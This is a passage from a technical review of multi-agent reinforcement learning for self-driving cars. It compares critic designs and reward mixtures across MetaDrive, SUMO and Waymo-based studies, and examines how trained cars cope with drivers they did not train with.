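The four sets agree only on the bottleneck, where the local critic did better. The local critic also did better both times on the random road network. Across all 20 comparisons, the mean-field critic was ahead in five, level in two and behind in 13. The four sets share code and settings, so they aren't fully independent, but they show no sign of a general benefit from giving PPO's critic the average of a car's neighbours.

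### Do changing neighbours explain the poor results?

Peng and colleagues suggest that centralised critics did badly because a car's neighbours change all the time, so the critic's input has no consistent meaning. If the nearest car falls back and another takes its place, the numbers in the first slot describe a different vehicle. Li and colleagues add that placing four cars' states side by side greatly enlarges the input. A car's observation in this simulator has 91 numbers, so if a car's state means its full observation, the side-by-side critic receives 455.

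Neither paper tested these explanations. Peng and colleagues compared several critic designs, but only at the roundabout. Averaging the neighbours' states gave steadier training than placing them side by side, and adding the neighbours' actions also helped. The result for averaging is consistent with both explanations, because averaging makes the critic's input smaller and also smooths the changes when one car replaces another.

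Other evidence is mixed. In Jensen and Goppelsroeder's particle worlds, a critic that listed the nearest agents in order of distance did at least as well as a full critic, although the order must have changed as the agents moved. However, those worlds had a fixed set of agents, while cars constantly enter and leave MetaDrive. In metadriverse's runs, the side-by-side critic beat the mean-field critic at the intersection, which also counts against the explanation.

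Simple experiments could separate the two causes. Keeping the same four cars in the same critic slots while they remained in the scene would make the input consistent without reducing its size. Filling the slots with states from an unrelated episode would keep the input just as large but make it useless. If the critic did as badly with real neighbours as with the unrelated states, it would be getting no benefit from the information about those neighbours.

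### Changing only the reward

Peng and colleagues also kept the critics local and changed what the cars were trained to maximise. In one version, they trained each car only on the neighbourhood reward. In another, they kept CoPO's mixture but drew the angles from a fixed narrow range around zero, so the cars stayed almost selfish.

| Scene | Own reward | Neighbourhood reward | Fixed mixture near zero | CoPO |
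|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 60.5 ± 5.8 | 66.8 ± 2.2 | 70.2 ± 2.7 | 79.0 ± 4.2 |
| Roundabout | 70.8 ± 2.0 | 65.7 ± 2.2 | 62.4 ± 7.3 | 73.7 ± 3.7 |
| Tollgate | 82.9 ± 2.8 | 57.3 ± 3.5 | 60.5 ± 5.8 | 86.1 ± 1.8 |
| Bottleneck | 72.4 ± 3.8 | 71.6 ± 1.2 | 71.3 ± 3.3 | 79.7 ± 2.9 |
| Parking lot | 61.1 ± 2.8 | 6.3 ± 1.4 | 59.1 ± 1.3 | 65.0 ± 1.6 |

At the intersection, CoPO raised the success rate by 18.5 points and the mean-field critic raised it by 7.3 points. The neighbourhood reward alone gave an intermediate result there, but it did worse than the car's own reward in the other four scenes and almost completely failed in the parking lot.

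Cars trained on the fixed mixture had a success rate 10 points higher at the intersection, and 22 points lower at the tollgate, than cars trained on their own reward. The two groups should have driven much alike, because the mixture gave little weight to neighbours. Small random changes to the reward, or the extra value network that the mixture requires, apparently had a large effect on training. Part of CoPO's advantage may therefore come from details of the method other than its concern for neighbours.

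A preliminary experiment on a roundabout avoids this difficulty, because it changed the cars' preferences without retraining them. During training, each car drew an angle between 0 and 90 degrees and received it as part of its observation. Peng and colleagues then tested the same policy several times, giving every car the same angle in each run. The success rate peaked at a particular angle. This supports the idea that some concern for neighbours helps, but the experiment covered only one easy scene.

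CoPO's lead also shrank in the newer simulator. At the intersection, it reached 77.8%, against 73.9% for independent PPO, a gap of about one standard error. It was slightly behind at the bottleneck and on the random road network. At the roundabout, the best method used neither shared information nor a social reward. It trained independent PPO in four phases, starting with a quarter of the cars and adding more in each later phase. It reached 81.5%, compared with 73.7% for CoPO and 64.6% for ordinary independent PPO.

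### Why paying every car the average failed

When each car received the average reward of all the cars in the scene, the success rate was 0% in all five scenes. A rough calculation supports Peng and colleagues' explanation that one car's action has little effect on the average. With 40 cars, a change in one car's reward changes the average by a fortieth as much, while the rewards of the other 39 cars add noise. If all the rewards vary independently and by the same amount, a car needs about 40 times as many samples to detect the effect of its own action as it would if it received only its own reward. But the parking lot starts with only 10 cars, which would require about 10 times as many samples, and training failed there too.

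Another possible contributor is that a car stops collecting rewards once it arrives. In Li and colleagues' version of the reward, arriving is worth 10 points and each metre driven is worth 1. When the reward is averaged over 40 cars, a car's own arrival adds only 0.25 points. If the other cars are moving at 5 metres a second, they add about 1 point to the average in every 0.2-second step, but a car shares in that only while it is still on the road. It would therefore collect more reward by not arriving. Peng and colleagues didn't examine this possibility.

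A centralised critic might reduce the noise in an average reward, because it sees all the cars and can predict more of the others' rewards than a local critic can. Pal and colleagues trained cars on the sum of all the cars' returns with a centralised critic, although their scenes differed in many other ways. The value of a centralised critic may thus depend on the reward, and a test with only one kind of reward would miss that.

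Peng and colleagues tried centralised critics within CoPO, where the mixture includes the neighbours' rewards. In the learning curves, success rates are lower than with local critics, and training is unstable in some scenes. Peng and colleagues again suggest changing neighbours as a possible reason.

### COIN's critic in dense traffic

COIN (2026) reports much larger gains from a centralised critic. Its success rates were 88.8% at the intersection, 90.7% at the roundabout and 96.3% at the bottleneck. The next-best method was CoPO at the intersection, with 75.2%, and independent TD3 at the roundabout and bottleneck, with 81.1% and 87.9%. At the intersection, COIN's cars collided in about 4% of cases, compared with 16% for CoPO's.

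COIN adds two things to independent TD3, the average reward of all the cars and a centralised critic to estimate it. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a version with the average reward and a local critic, or one with a centralised critic and only individual rewards, so their results can't show which addition produced the gain.

COIN's ablations show that a centralised critic and an average reward weren't enough by themselves to beat independent TD3. COIN's critic has two extra modules. One learns to predict how one car will affect another's next observation, state and reward, and passes a compact description of that influence to the rest of the critic. The other uses attention to decide which cars matter most. With both modules removed, COIN still had the centralised critic and the average reward, but its success rate was 67.6% at the intersection and 80.1% at the roundabout, compared with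 72.7% and 81.1% for independent TD3.

One ablation changed what the critic receives by letting the attention module connect only cars within 40 metres of one another instead of all the cars. Success at the intersection fell from 88.8% to 83.3%, with spreads of 10.1 and 11.7 points. How strong this evidence is depends on what counts as a separate trial. The gap would be more than four standard errors if all 160 test episodes were independent, but only one if most of the variation came from the eight training runs. Zhang and colleagues report extremely small p-values for COIN's lead over CoPO and over TraCo, another method with a centralised critic, and these also depend on what counts as a separate trial.

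Even if the gap is real, it may not come from the information the critic receives. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the critic's attention module with one that combines the same cars' data in a simpler way, and success at the intersection fell to 83.3%, the same rate as when they restricted the attention module to nearby cars.

### A better critic for mixed traffic

*Dual-Interaction-Aware Cooperative Control Strategy for Alleviating Mixed Traffic Congestion*, also from 2026, has a cleaner ablation of the critic, but both critics it compares are centralised. The experiments simulated a 1.3-kilometre road in SUMO, with stretches where a quarter or half of the lanes are lost. Training used 10 automated cars among 15 modelled human drivers, with three seeds and three million steps per method.

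The baselines were traffic with only human drivers, SUMO's own cooperative automated cars, standard MAPPO, and MAPPO with an improved policy that treats automated and human-driven neighbours differently. The full method kept the improved policy but replaced the standard critic with one that links each vehicle to its neighbours and uses attention to relate their interactions to the overall traffic state. Both critics had access to the full state of the scene.

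The new critic didn't always help. In the training traffic, where the road lost a quarter of its lanes, cars averaged 19.0 m/s with it and 20.8 m/s with the standard critic. SUMO's cooperative cars averaged 17.1 m/s. The new critic did better in more crowded tests. With 40 vehicles and half the lanes gone, it raised the average speed from 10.8 to 12.7 m/s and lowered the rate of safety-critical events, such as near misses and emergency braking, from 23.8% to 8.8%. These results concern the design of a centralised critic. They can't show whether pooling information was necessary, because none of the methods had a critic that received only a car's own observation.

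The study also varied the reward while keeping the rest of the method fixed. All the automated cars share one reward, which combines their individual scores with a score for their average speed. The individual scores don't count equally, because cars that are doing badly get more weight:

weight of car i = exp(−rᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(−rⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ sets how strongly the reward favours the worst-off car. If two cars score 0 and −1, the second gets 62% of the weight at τ = 2 and almost all of it at τ = 0.05. Training worked best when τ started at 2 and fell to 0.05 over the first half of the run. A fixed value of 0.05 made training unstable, and fixed values of 2 and 10 gave weaker results.

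The best weight for the individual scores was 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and weights too far above or below it raised the collision rate. This resembles CoPO's finding that a mixture works better than either extreme, but here no car has its own reward, so the weight determines the team's goal rather than how selfish each car is.

### What a matched test would need

The next table shows which combinations of reward and critic each study trained. A "social" reward here includes other cars' rewards, and a centralised critic receives other cars' data.

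| Study | Own reward, local critic | Own reward, centralised critic | Social reward, local critic | Social reward, centralised critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | PPO | PPO | PPO | PPO, learning curves only |
| Zhang and colleagues | PPO and TD3 | PPO | PPO | TD3 |
| the dual-interaction study | none | none | none | PPO |

A fair test would use the same algorithm in all four columns to measure the effect of the critic under each reward. It would then repeat the experiment with a second algorithm, because switching from PPO to TD3 made a large difference in Zhang and colleagues' runs, and a critic that scores actions may benefit from shared information differently from one that serves as a baseline.

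The two versions in each pair should differ only in the critic's input. The cars should share a policy network in both versions or in neither, and the two critics should have the same number of layers and similar numbers of weights. The version with unrelated cars' states in the extra input slots would test whether any difference comes from the information or from the size of the input.

Li and colleagues used the same PPO settings for local and centralised critics. This may favour one of them, because a critic with five times as many inputs may need a different learning rate. It would be fairer to try the same number of settings for each version and choose the best for each using seeds that aren't used in the final comparison.

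All the versions should run in the same release of the simulator, with the same reward and the same number of steps. Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper would bring back the problem with the MetaDrive results. Researchers should also decide in advance how to score each run. Testing the final policy is better than taking the highest success rate during training, which favours methods whose performance fluctuates. Researchers should count successes, collisions and cars that never arrive separately, because a policy can avoid collisions by keeping the cars still.

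The number of seeds depends on how much results vary between training runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

n = 15.7 × σ² / Δ²

training runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. For a difference of 5 points, that means 16 runs if σ is 5, about 51 if σ is 9 (as at the intersection in Li and colleagues' rerun), and about 160 if σ is 16 (as at the bottleneck). With eight runs and a σ of 9, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points, which is more than the mean-field critic gained or lost at the intersection in any of the four sets.

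Training each version 50 times is now practical because a PufferDrive run takes about 15 minutes. Two versions with 51 runs each would take a little over a day on one GPU, and somewhat longer with a larger critic. But many of the recorded Waymo scenes in those runs involve little conflict, so researchers would have to select or build scenes in which cars compete for the same gap.

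## Do the trained cars cope with drivers they did not train with?

In the MetaDrive comparisons, every moving car ran the policy under test, so each car met only copies of itself. On a public road, a car would mostly meet drivers it did not train with. A car that does well among copies can do badly among these drivers, because some of what it learned works only if the other cars have learned it too.

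### Habits that only training partners share

Suppose one group of cars, trained together at the crossroads from the payoff table, learns to let the car from the right go first. A second group, trained with a different random seed, learns to let the car from the left go first. Within either group, the cars earn an average of 2 each, the highest average possible under the table. Suppose a car from the first group then meets one from the second. If the first group's car comes from the right, both go and crash, and each gets −10. If it comes from the left, both wait and get 0. When the two cases are equally likely, each car averages −5.

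A centralised critic gives little protection when the trained cars meet drivers they did not train with. In the first group, a local critic learns that going from the right is worth 3, because the other car always waits. A centralised critic can also represent the value of −10 for both cars going. But once the cars have formed the habit, they almost never both go in training, so that value hardly affects the policy.

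*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* calls such habits "alien" conventions, which work among copies of the same car but are incompatible with people. It traces them to rewards that many driving styles satisfy equally well. A car rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

Human drivers also can't give a critic their observations or intentions. For a simulated human, the simulator can supply hidden numbers such as SUMO's assertiveness value, but a designer made those numbers up. For a recorded human, it can supply positions, speeds and the path the driver later took, but not what the driver would have done if the learning car had behaved differently. In mixed traffic, the critic therefore lacks some of the information that is supposed to give it an advantage.

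### Changing the traffic in the CoPO tests

Peng and colleagues tested their trained cars with more and fewer vehicles than in training. At the roundabout and the intersection, cars trained with independent PPO or the mean-field critic did worse in sparse traffic than in denser traffic, although an emptier road should be easier. Cars trained with CoPO did not have this problem in those two scenes. In the parking lot, all the methods overfitted somewhat to the number of cars in training.

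In another test, a rule-based driver controlled 25%, 50% or 75% of the vehicles. It combined cruising, lane changes and emergency stops with standard models such as the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car ahead. The table gives success rates in percent by share of rule-driven cars.

| Scene | Independent PPO, 0% | 25% | 75% | CoPO, 0% | 25% | 75% |
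|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 60.5 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 79.0 | 78.4 | 82.1 |
| Roundabout | 70.8 | 55.2 | 50.5 | 73.7 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| Tollgate | 82.9 | 43.6 | 40.2 | 86.1 | 85.7 | 84.7 |
| Bottleneck | 72.4 | 66.0 | 64.9 | 79.7 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| Parking lot | 61.1 | 56.1 | 49.7 | 65.0 | 62.6 | 38.5 |

Independent PPO did worse in every scene, and at the tollgate its success rate halved when a quarter of the cars were unfamiliar. CoPO held up much better except in the parking lot. Peng and colleagues credit the random angles that CoPO's cars draw in training, which expose each car to neighbours with different degrees of selfishness. The results have no error margins, though, and a rule-driven car may crash or block the road. The test also did not include the mean-field critic, so it shows that the training method matters for robustness but not whether the critic's input does.

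Independent learners have the same weakness in racing. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), independent PPO agents observed their opponents in training but still overfitted to them, and became brittle as the number of racers changed. Agents that trained against saved earlier versions of their own policies completed about 90% of four-agent races. In one such method, league play, agents also trained against other kinds of policy. They crashed 23% of the time, averaged over races of different sizes, compared with 78% for agents that had trained alone.

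### Negotiating on a street too narrow for two cars

The best evidence that cars trained with shared information can cope with drivers they did not train with comes from *Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios* (Killing, Villaflor and Dolan, 2021), which simulated two cars driving towards each other on a residential street. Parked cars on both sides left room for only one of them to pass at a time, so one had to pull into a gap. Neither had priority, and they couldn't communicate. Each car repeatedly chose whether to carry on, pull over or stop in the middle.

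Each car also had a cooperativeness value c between 0 and 0.5, which the other car could not observe. When the cars were within 80 metres of each other, each received a reward proportional to

(1 − c) × own speed + c × other car's speed

A car with c = 0 was rewarded only for its own progress, and one with c = 0.5 was rewarded equally for its own and the other car's. Training drew a random value of c for each car. The time between decisions also varied at random, from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so a car couldn't rely on the other's timing.

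The policy received only the car's own observation, which consisted of simulated radar and ultrasonic readings and data about the car itself. The critic also received the other car's cooperativeness, steering angle and acceleration. The critic's values for the three manoeuvres determined a target probability for each, and the policy learned to match those targets as closely as it could without the extra information. The same observation could occur with drivers who differed in cooperativeness, so the policy had to learn behaviour that worked for a range of drivers.

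The cars succeeded 99.09% of the time against copies of themselves and 99.05% against policies from other training runs, which they had not trained with. Results varied less across pairings of cooperative and selfish drivers when the opponent came from another run. Killing and colleagues suspect that two copies share the same weakness and fail together, while a policy from another run can often compensate for it. Independent DQN succeeded 97.30% of the time against copies of itself, so it failed about three times as often. The better of two hand-written rules reached 96.40%.

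This is a success for centralised training, but the unfamiliar drivers were similar to the ones the cars had trained with. They were trained with the same algorithm, reward formula, set of manoeuvres and programme, and differed only in their random seeds. The cars also couldn't pull over to the left, so they all passed on the same side. Without that restriction, the passing side is one of the conventions on which separately trained groups could most easily have disagreed.

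The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the critic's three extra facts, because the closest independent method, soft Q-learning, had no separate policy network. That method succeeded 97.11% of the time. Killing and colleagues did not report how the independent learners performed with drivers they had not trained with.

### Cars that expect others to make way

A car that has trained only with copies of itself may rely too much on other drivers to cooperate. Sisask and colleagues, in a study from August 2026, name this as one likely reason why the policies they trained for Tartu fell short of Gigaflow. On the CARLA simulator's routes, their policy sometimes tried to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it. The passing car and the oncoming car braked in time, but then neither moved. Another copy of the policy might have found a way out, but CARLA's own drivers did nothing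 to resolve the standoff.

Cars got stuck in 17% of the CARLA scenarios, though some had stopped in the middle of a tight turn. Gigaflow's policy had no such blockages on any of the three sets of routes compared. On the two sets other than the official test routes, the Tartu networks scored between 17 and 27 out of 100, while Gigaflow scored 99 and 92.

Most of this gap has other causes. The Tartu cars left their route in 45% of scenarios, often because they turned the wrong way at a junction. Unlike Gigaflow, they also hadn't trained on CARLA's maps.

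Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations by the trained cars. In 62%, no other vehicle was at the junction or the car had no need to interact with one. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The policy had learned to respond to approaching cars rather than to the sign, which works as long as all drivers do the same.

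They then repeated their 63 encounters between main-road and side-road cars with the stop lines hidden from the cars. Which car gave way changed in only one encounter. A human driver on the main road would expect the car behind the line to wait, but the Tartu cars had been deciding who gave way without using the line.

The cars also did not reliably yield to pedestrians. They stopped in 39% of cases when a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, and 15% drove across in front of pedestrians who were already walking.

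These cars trained with varied partners, because each drew its own reward weights and some put little weight on avoiding crashes. Late in training, 49% of crashes involved at least one car from the tenth with the lowest such weight, although only about 19% of all pairs include one of these cars. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision takes both drivers. Training with careless partners therefore doesn't guarantee that a careful car can compensate for them.

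More training may not fix these habits. *CounterPlay* (2026) examined a policy that had completed 100 billion steps of self-play, also with varied reward weights. It still failed among unfamiliar drivers, colliding with IDM cars at an intersection and nearly stopping for long periods in front of cars driven by a separate PPO policy. Further training brought only limited gains.

*CounterPlay* instead returns the car to an earlier point in a failed drive, searches for a different way of driving from there and trains the policy to drive that way. After a billion steps of this training, the policy improved in all eight kinds of test traffic, with the largest gains against drivers unlike those it originally trained with.

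### Training one car among recorded and rule-driven traffic

An alternative to self-play is to train one car while recordings and rules control the others. The car then has partners other than itself, but they hardly negotiate. *DriveZero* (September 2026), the carmaker Xiaomi's report on its self-driving system, compares the two approaches. In the standard version, PPO trained one car in scenes from the nuPlan dataset, half with recorded traffic and half with rule-based IDM drivers. In the self-play version, the policy also drove up to ten of the other vehicles.

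The single-car version averaged 93.01 out of 100 over six nuPlan tests, and the best self-play version averaged 93.11, with each ahead in three of the six. Three other self-play versions, with extra noise or data augmentation, averaged between 92.2 and 92.4, so the training details mattered more than the choice between single-car and self-play training.

The amount of training also differed. Self-play ran for twice as many updates but with a quarter as many simulated scenes at a time, so it went through half as many scenes in total. However, it collected experience from several cars in each scene.

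The nuPlan tests did not use unfamiliar drivers either, since the other vehicles follow recordings or IDM, as they did in the single car's training. *DriveZero* notes that such a benchmark doesn't reward more natural interaction. Xiaomi trains its real cars with self-play because recorded and rule-driven traffic doesn't respond as real drivers do. It has tested this approach on a small fleet, including on a crowded city road, but gives no comparison with single-car training there.

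*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* found that single-car training has its own form of overfitting. Cars trained against recorded human drivers caused collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of scenes among such drivers, but in 0.8–1.2% of scenes among copies of themselves. The recordings never react, so these cars had never trained with others that responded to them.

### Keeping policies near human driving

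Another remedy is to let the cars learn from one another but penalise them for drifting away from human behaviour. Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky introduced a method of this kind, human-regularised PPO, in 2024. The program first trains a network to imitate recorded drivers, then freezes it as an *anchor*. During self-play, the policy minimises

PPO's loss + λ × average KL(anchor's action probabilities ‖ policy's action probabilities)

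The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when they match. Suppose human drivers coming from the left at the crossroads wait 90% of the time, while a self-play policy goes 90% of the time. The divergence is then 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76. With λ = 0.075, the value in the 2026 study, the penalty is 0.13, which is tiny next to the −10 for a crash. But both conventions earn the same reward when the policy drives with copies of itself, so a small penalty can determine which one it learns. The method should work best from the start of training, because a group that has already settled on the wrong convention would have to go through crashes to change it.

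A slow simulator limited the 2024 version, which trained on only 200 scenes. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* scaled the idea up to 20 billion steps and tested it among recorded human drivers in 10,000 scenes not used in training. Pure self-play caused a collision in 2.1% of these scenes. Adding an anchor trained on 30 minutes of human driving reduced the rate to 0.7%. The rate was 0.6% with 3 hours of data and 0.8% with 30 hours, so more data brought no clear gain. Self-play supplied most of the skill, since the 30-minute anchor on its own completed only 37% of scenes without crashing or leaving the road.

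The anchored cars' remaining crashes were also milder. Among the collisions that the pure self-play cars caused, 23.3% changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles an hour, compared with 2.0% for the anchored cars. The anchored cars kept longer distances, yielded more at junctions and took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds for the pure self-play cars.

With the anchor, the share of scenes in which the car left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%, so the overall success rate stayed at about 97%. In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the anchored cars still caused collisions in 2.1–2.8% of cases.

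*SPACeR*, from October 2025, replaces the small anchor with a large model of human traffic that receives the whole scene, while the policy still receives only its own car's view. The large model rates how human each action is, and a KL penalty pulls the policy's probabilities towards the model's. The table compares the methods on Waymo's realism score, from 0 to 1, and on the average distance between the simulated car and the human driver's path, using the closest of several attempts.

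| Method | Realism | Distance from the human path |
|---|---|---|
| PPO self-play | 0.710 | 12.7 m |
| Human-regularised PPO | 0.716 | 12.3 m |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 4.1 m |
| CAT-K, a large imitation model | 0.766 | 1.5 m |

SPACeR's policy came close to the imitation model's realism with about a fiftieth as many weights. Most of the gain came from the KL penalty. In a separate test, the KL penalty alone raised realism from 0.70 to 0.73, while rating individual actions alone lowered it to 0.69.

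Human-regularised PPO barely improved on plain self-play in SPACeR, but in the 2026 study an anchor built from 30 minutes of data raised realism from 0.680 to 0.725. The two experiments used different simulators, and SPACeR's runs were one-twentieth as long.

SPACeR's result may not be due to shared information. Its reference model receives every car's state, but it was also far larger than the human-regularised baseline's anchor, and policies trained with a reference model whose realism score was only 0.64 still scored about 0.73. The score is also imperfect, because a car loses points for driving straight on safely if the recorded human turned into a car park.

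Researchers can also make the training partners more varied without using human data. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, half of the cars earn rewards for putting their neighbours into situations where the policy's uncertainty is high. Without further training, the resulting policy scored 99.12% on nuPlan scenes and 82.39% on Argoverse 2 scenes, compared with 97.97% and 78.03% for ordinary self-play. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested its policies among recorded humans and in *cross-play*, which pairs policies from different training runs, and its gains held in both tests.

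### What a centralised critic could change

A centralised critic is most likely to help when the training traffic is varied and the differences between drivers are hidden. On the narrow street, the critic was given the other car's level of cooperativeness, so it did not have to treat the difference between polite and pushy drivers as noise. Experiments by McAlinden and colleagues with untrained teammates support this, since learning was often better when the critic received the teammates' histories. In both cases, though, a designer had to include the varied partners in the training.

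For real human drivers, the critic would have to estimate any information it can't be given. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, recommends critics that separate uncertainty caused by another driver's own unpredictability from uncertainty caused by the critic's lack of experience with such drivers. Only the second kind shrinks with more varied training, so a program could use it to choose which training partners to add.

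Extra information during training could also make the cars worse at coping with unfamiliar drivers. A critic that closely tracks the other cars' current behaviour gives the policy an up-to-date signal about those particular cars, which may help the group settle sooner on a convention that other drivers don't share. Lowe and colleagues found this kind of overfitting with MADDPG and responded by training several sub-policies per agent.

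The information given to the critic can also discourage a car from finding things out. When a car meets an unfamiliar driver at a crossroads, it can gain by edging forward to see whether the other driver will give way. But a critic that receives that driver's temperament and not the car's own history gives no credit for the information gained, just as it gave the car behind the lorry no credit for looking. The remedy is again to give the critic the car's history as well.

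Several of the Tartu failures, such as the ignored stop signs and the detours round red lights, came from gaps in the reward and don't depend on the critic. Even a critic that receives every car's observation can't learn from them that the law gives the main road priority, so that has to come from the reward or from human data. A better-informed critic might help the cars learn more quickly to resolve the standoffs, but only if some of the cars in training don't back down.

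Peng and colleagues' test with different numbers of cars is the closest to a direct comparison, and cars trained with either the local critic or the mean-field critic failed it. A stronger test would be to train several groups of cars with each critic, keeping everything else the same, and then pair cars from different groups and add human-like drivers that none of them had met.
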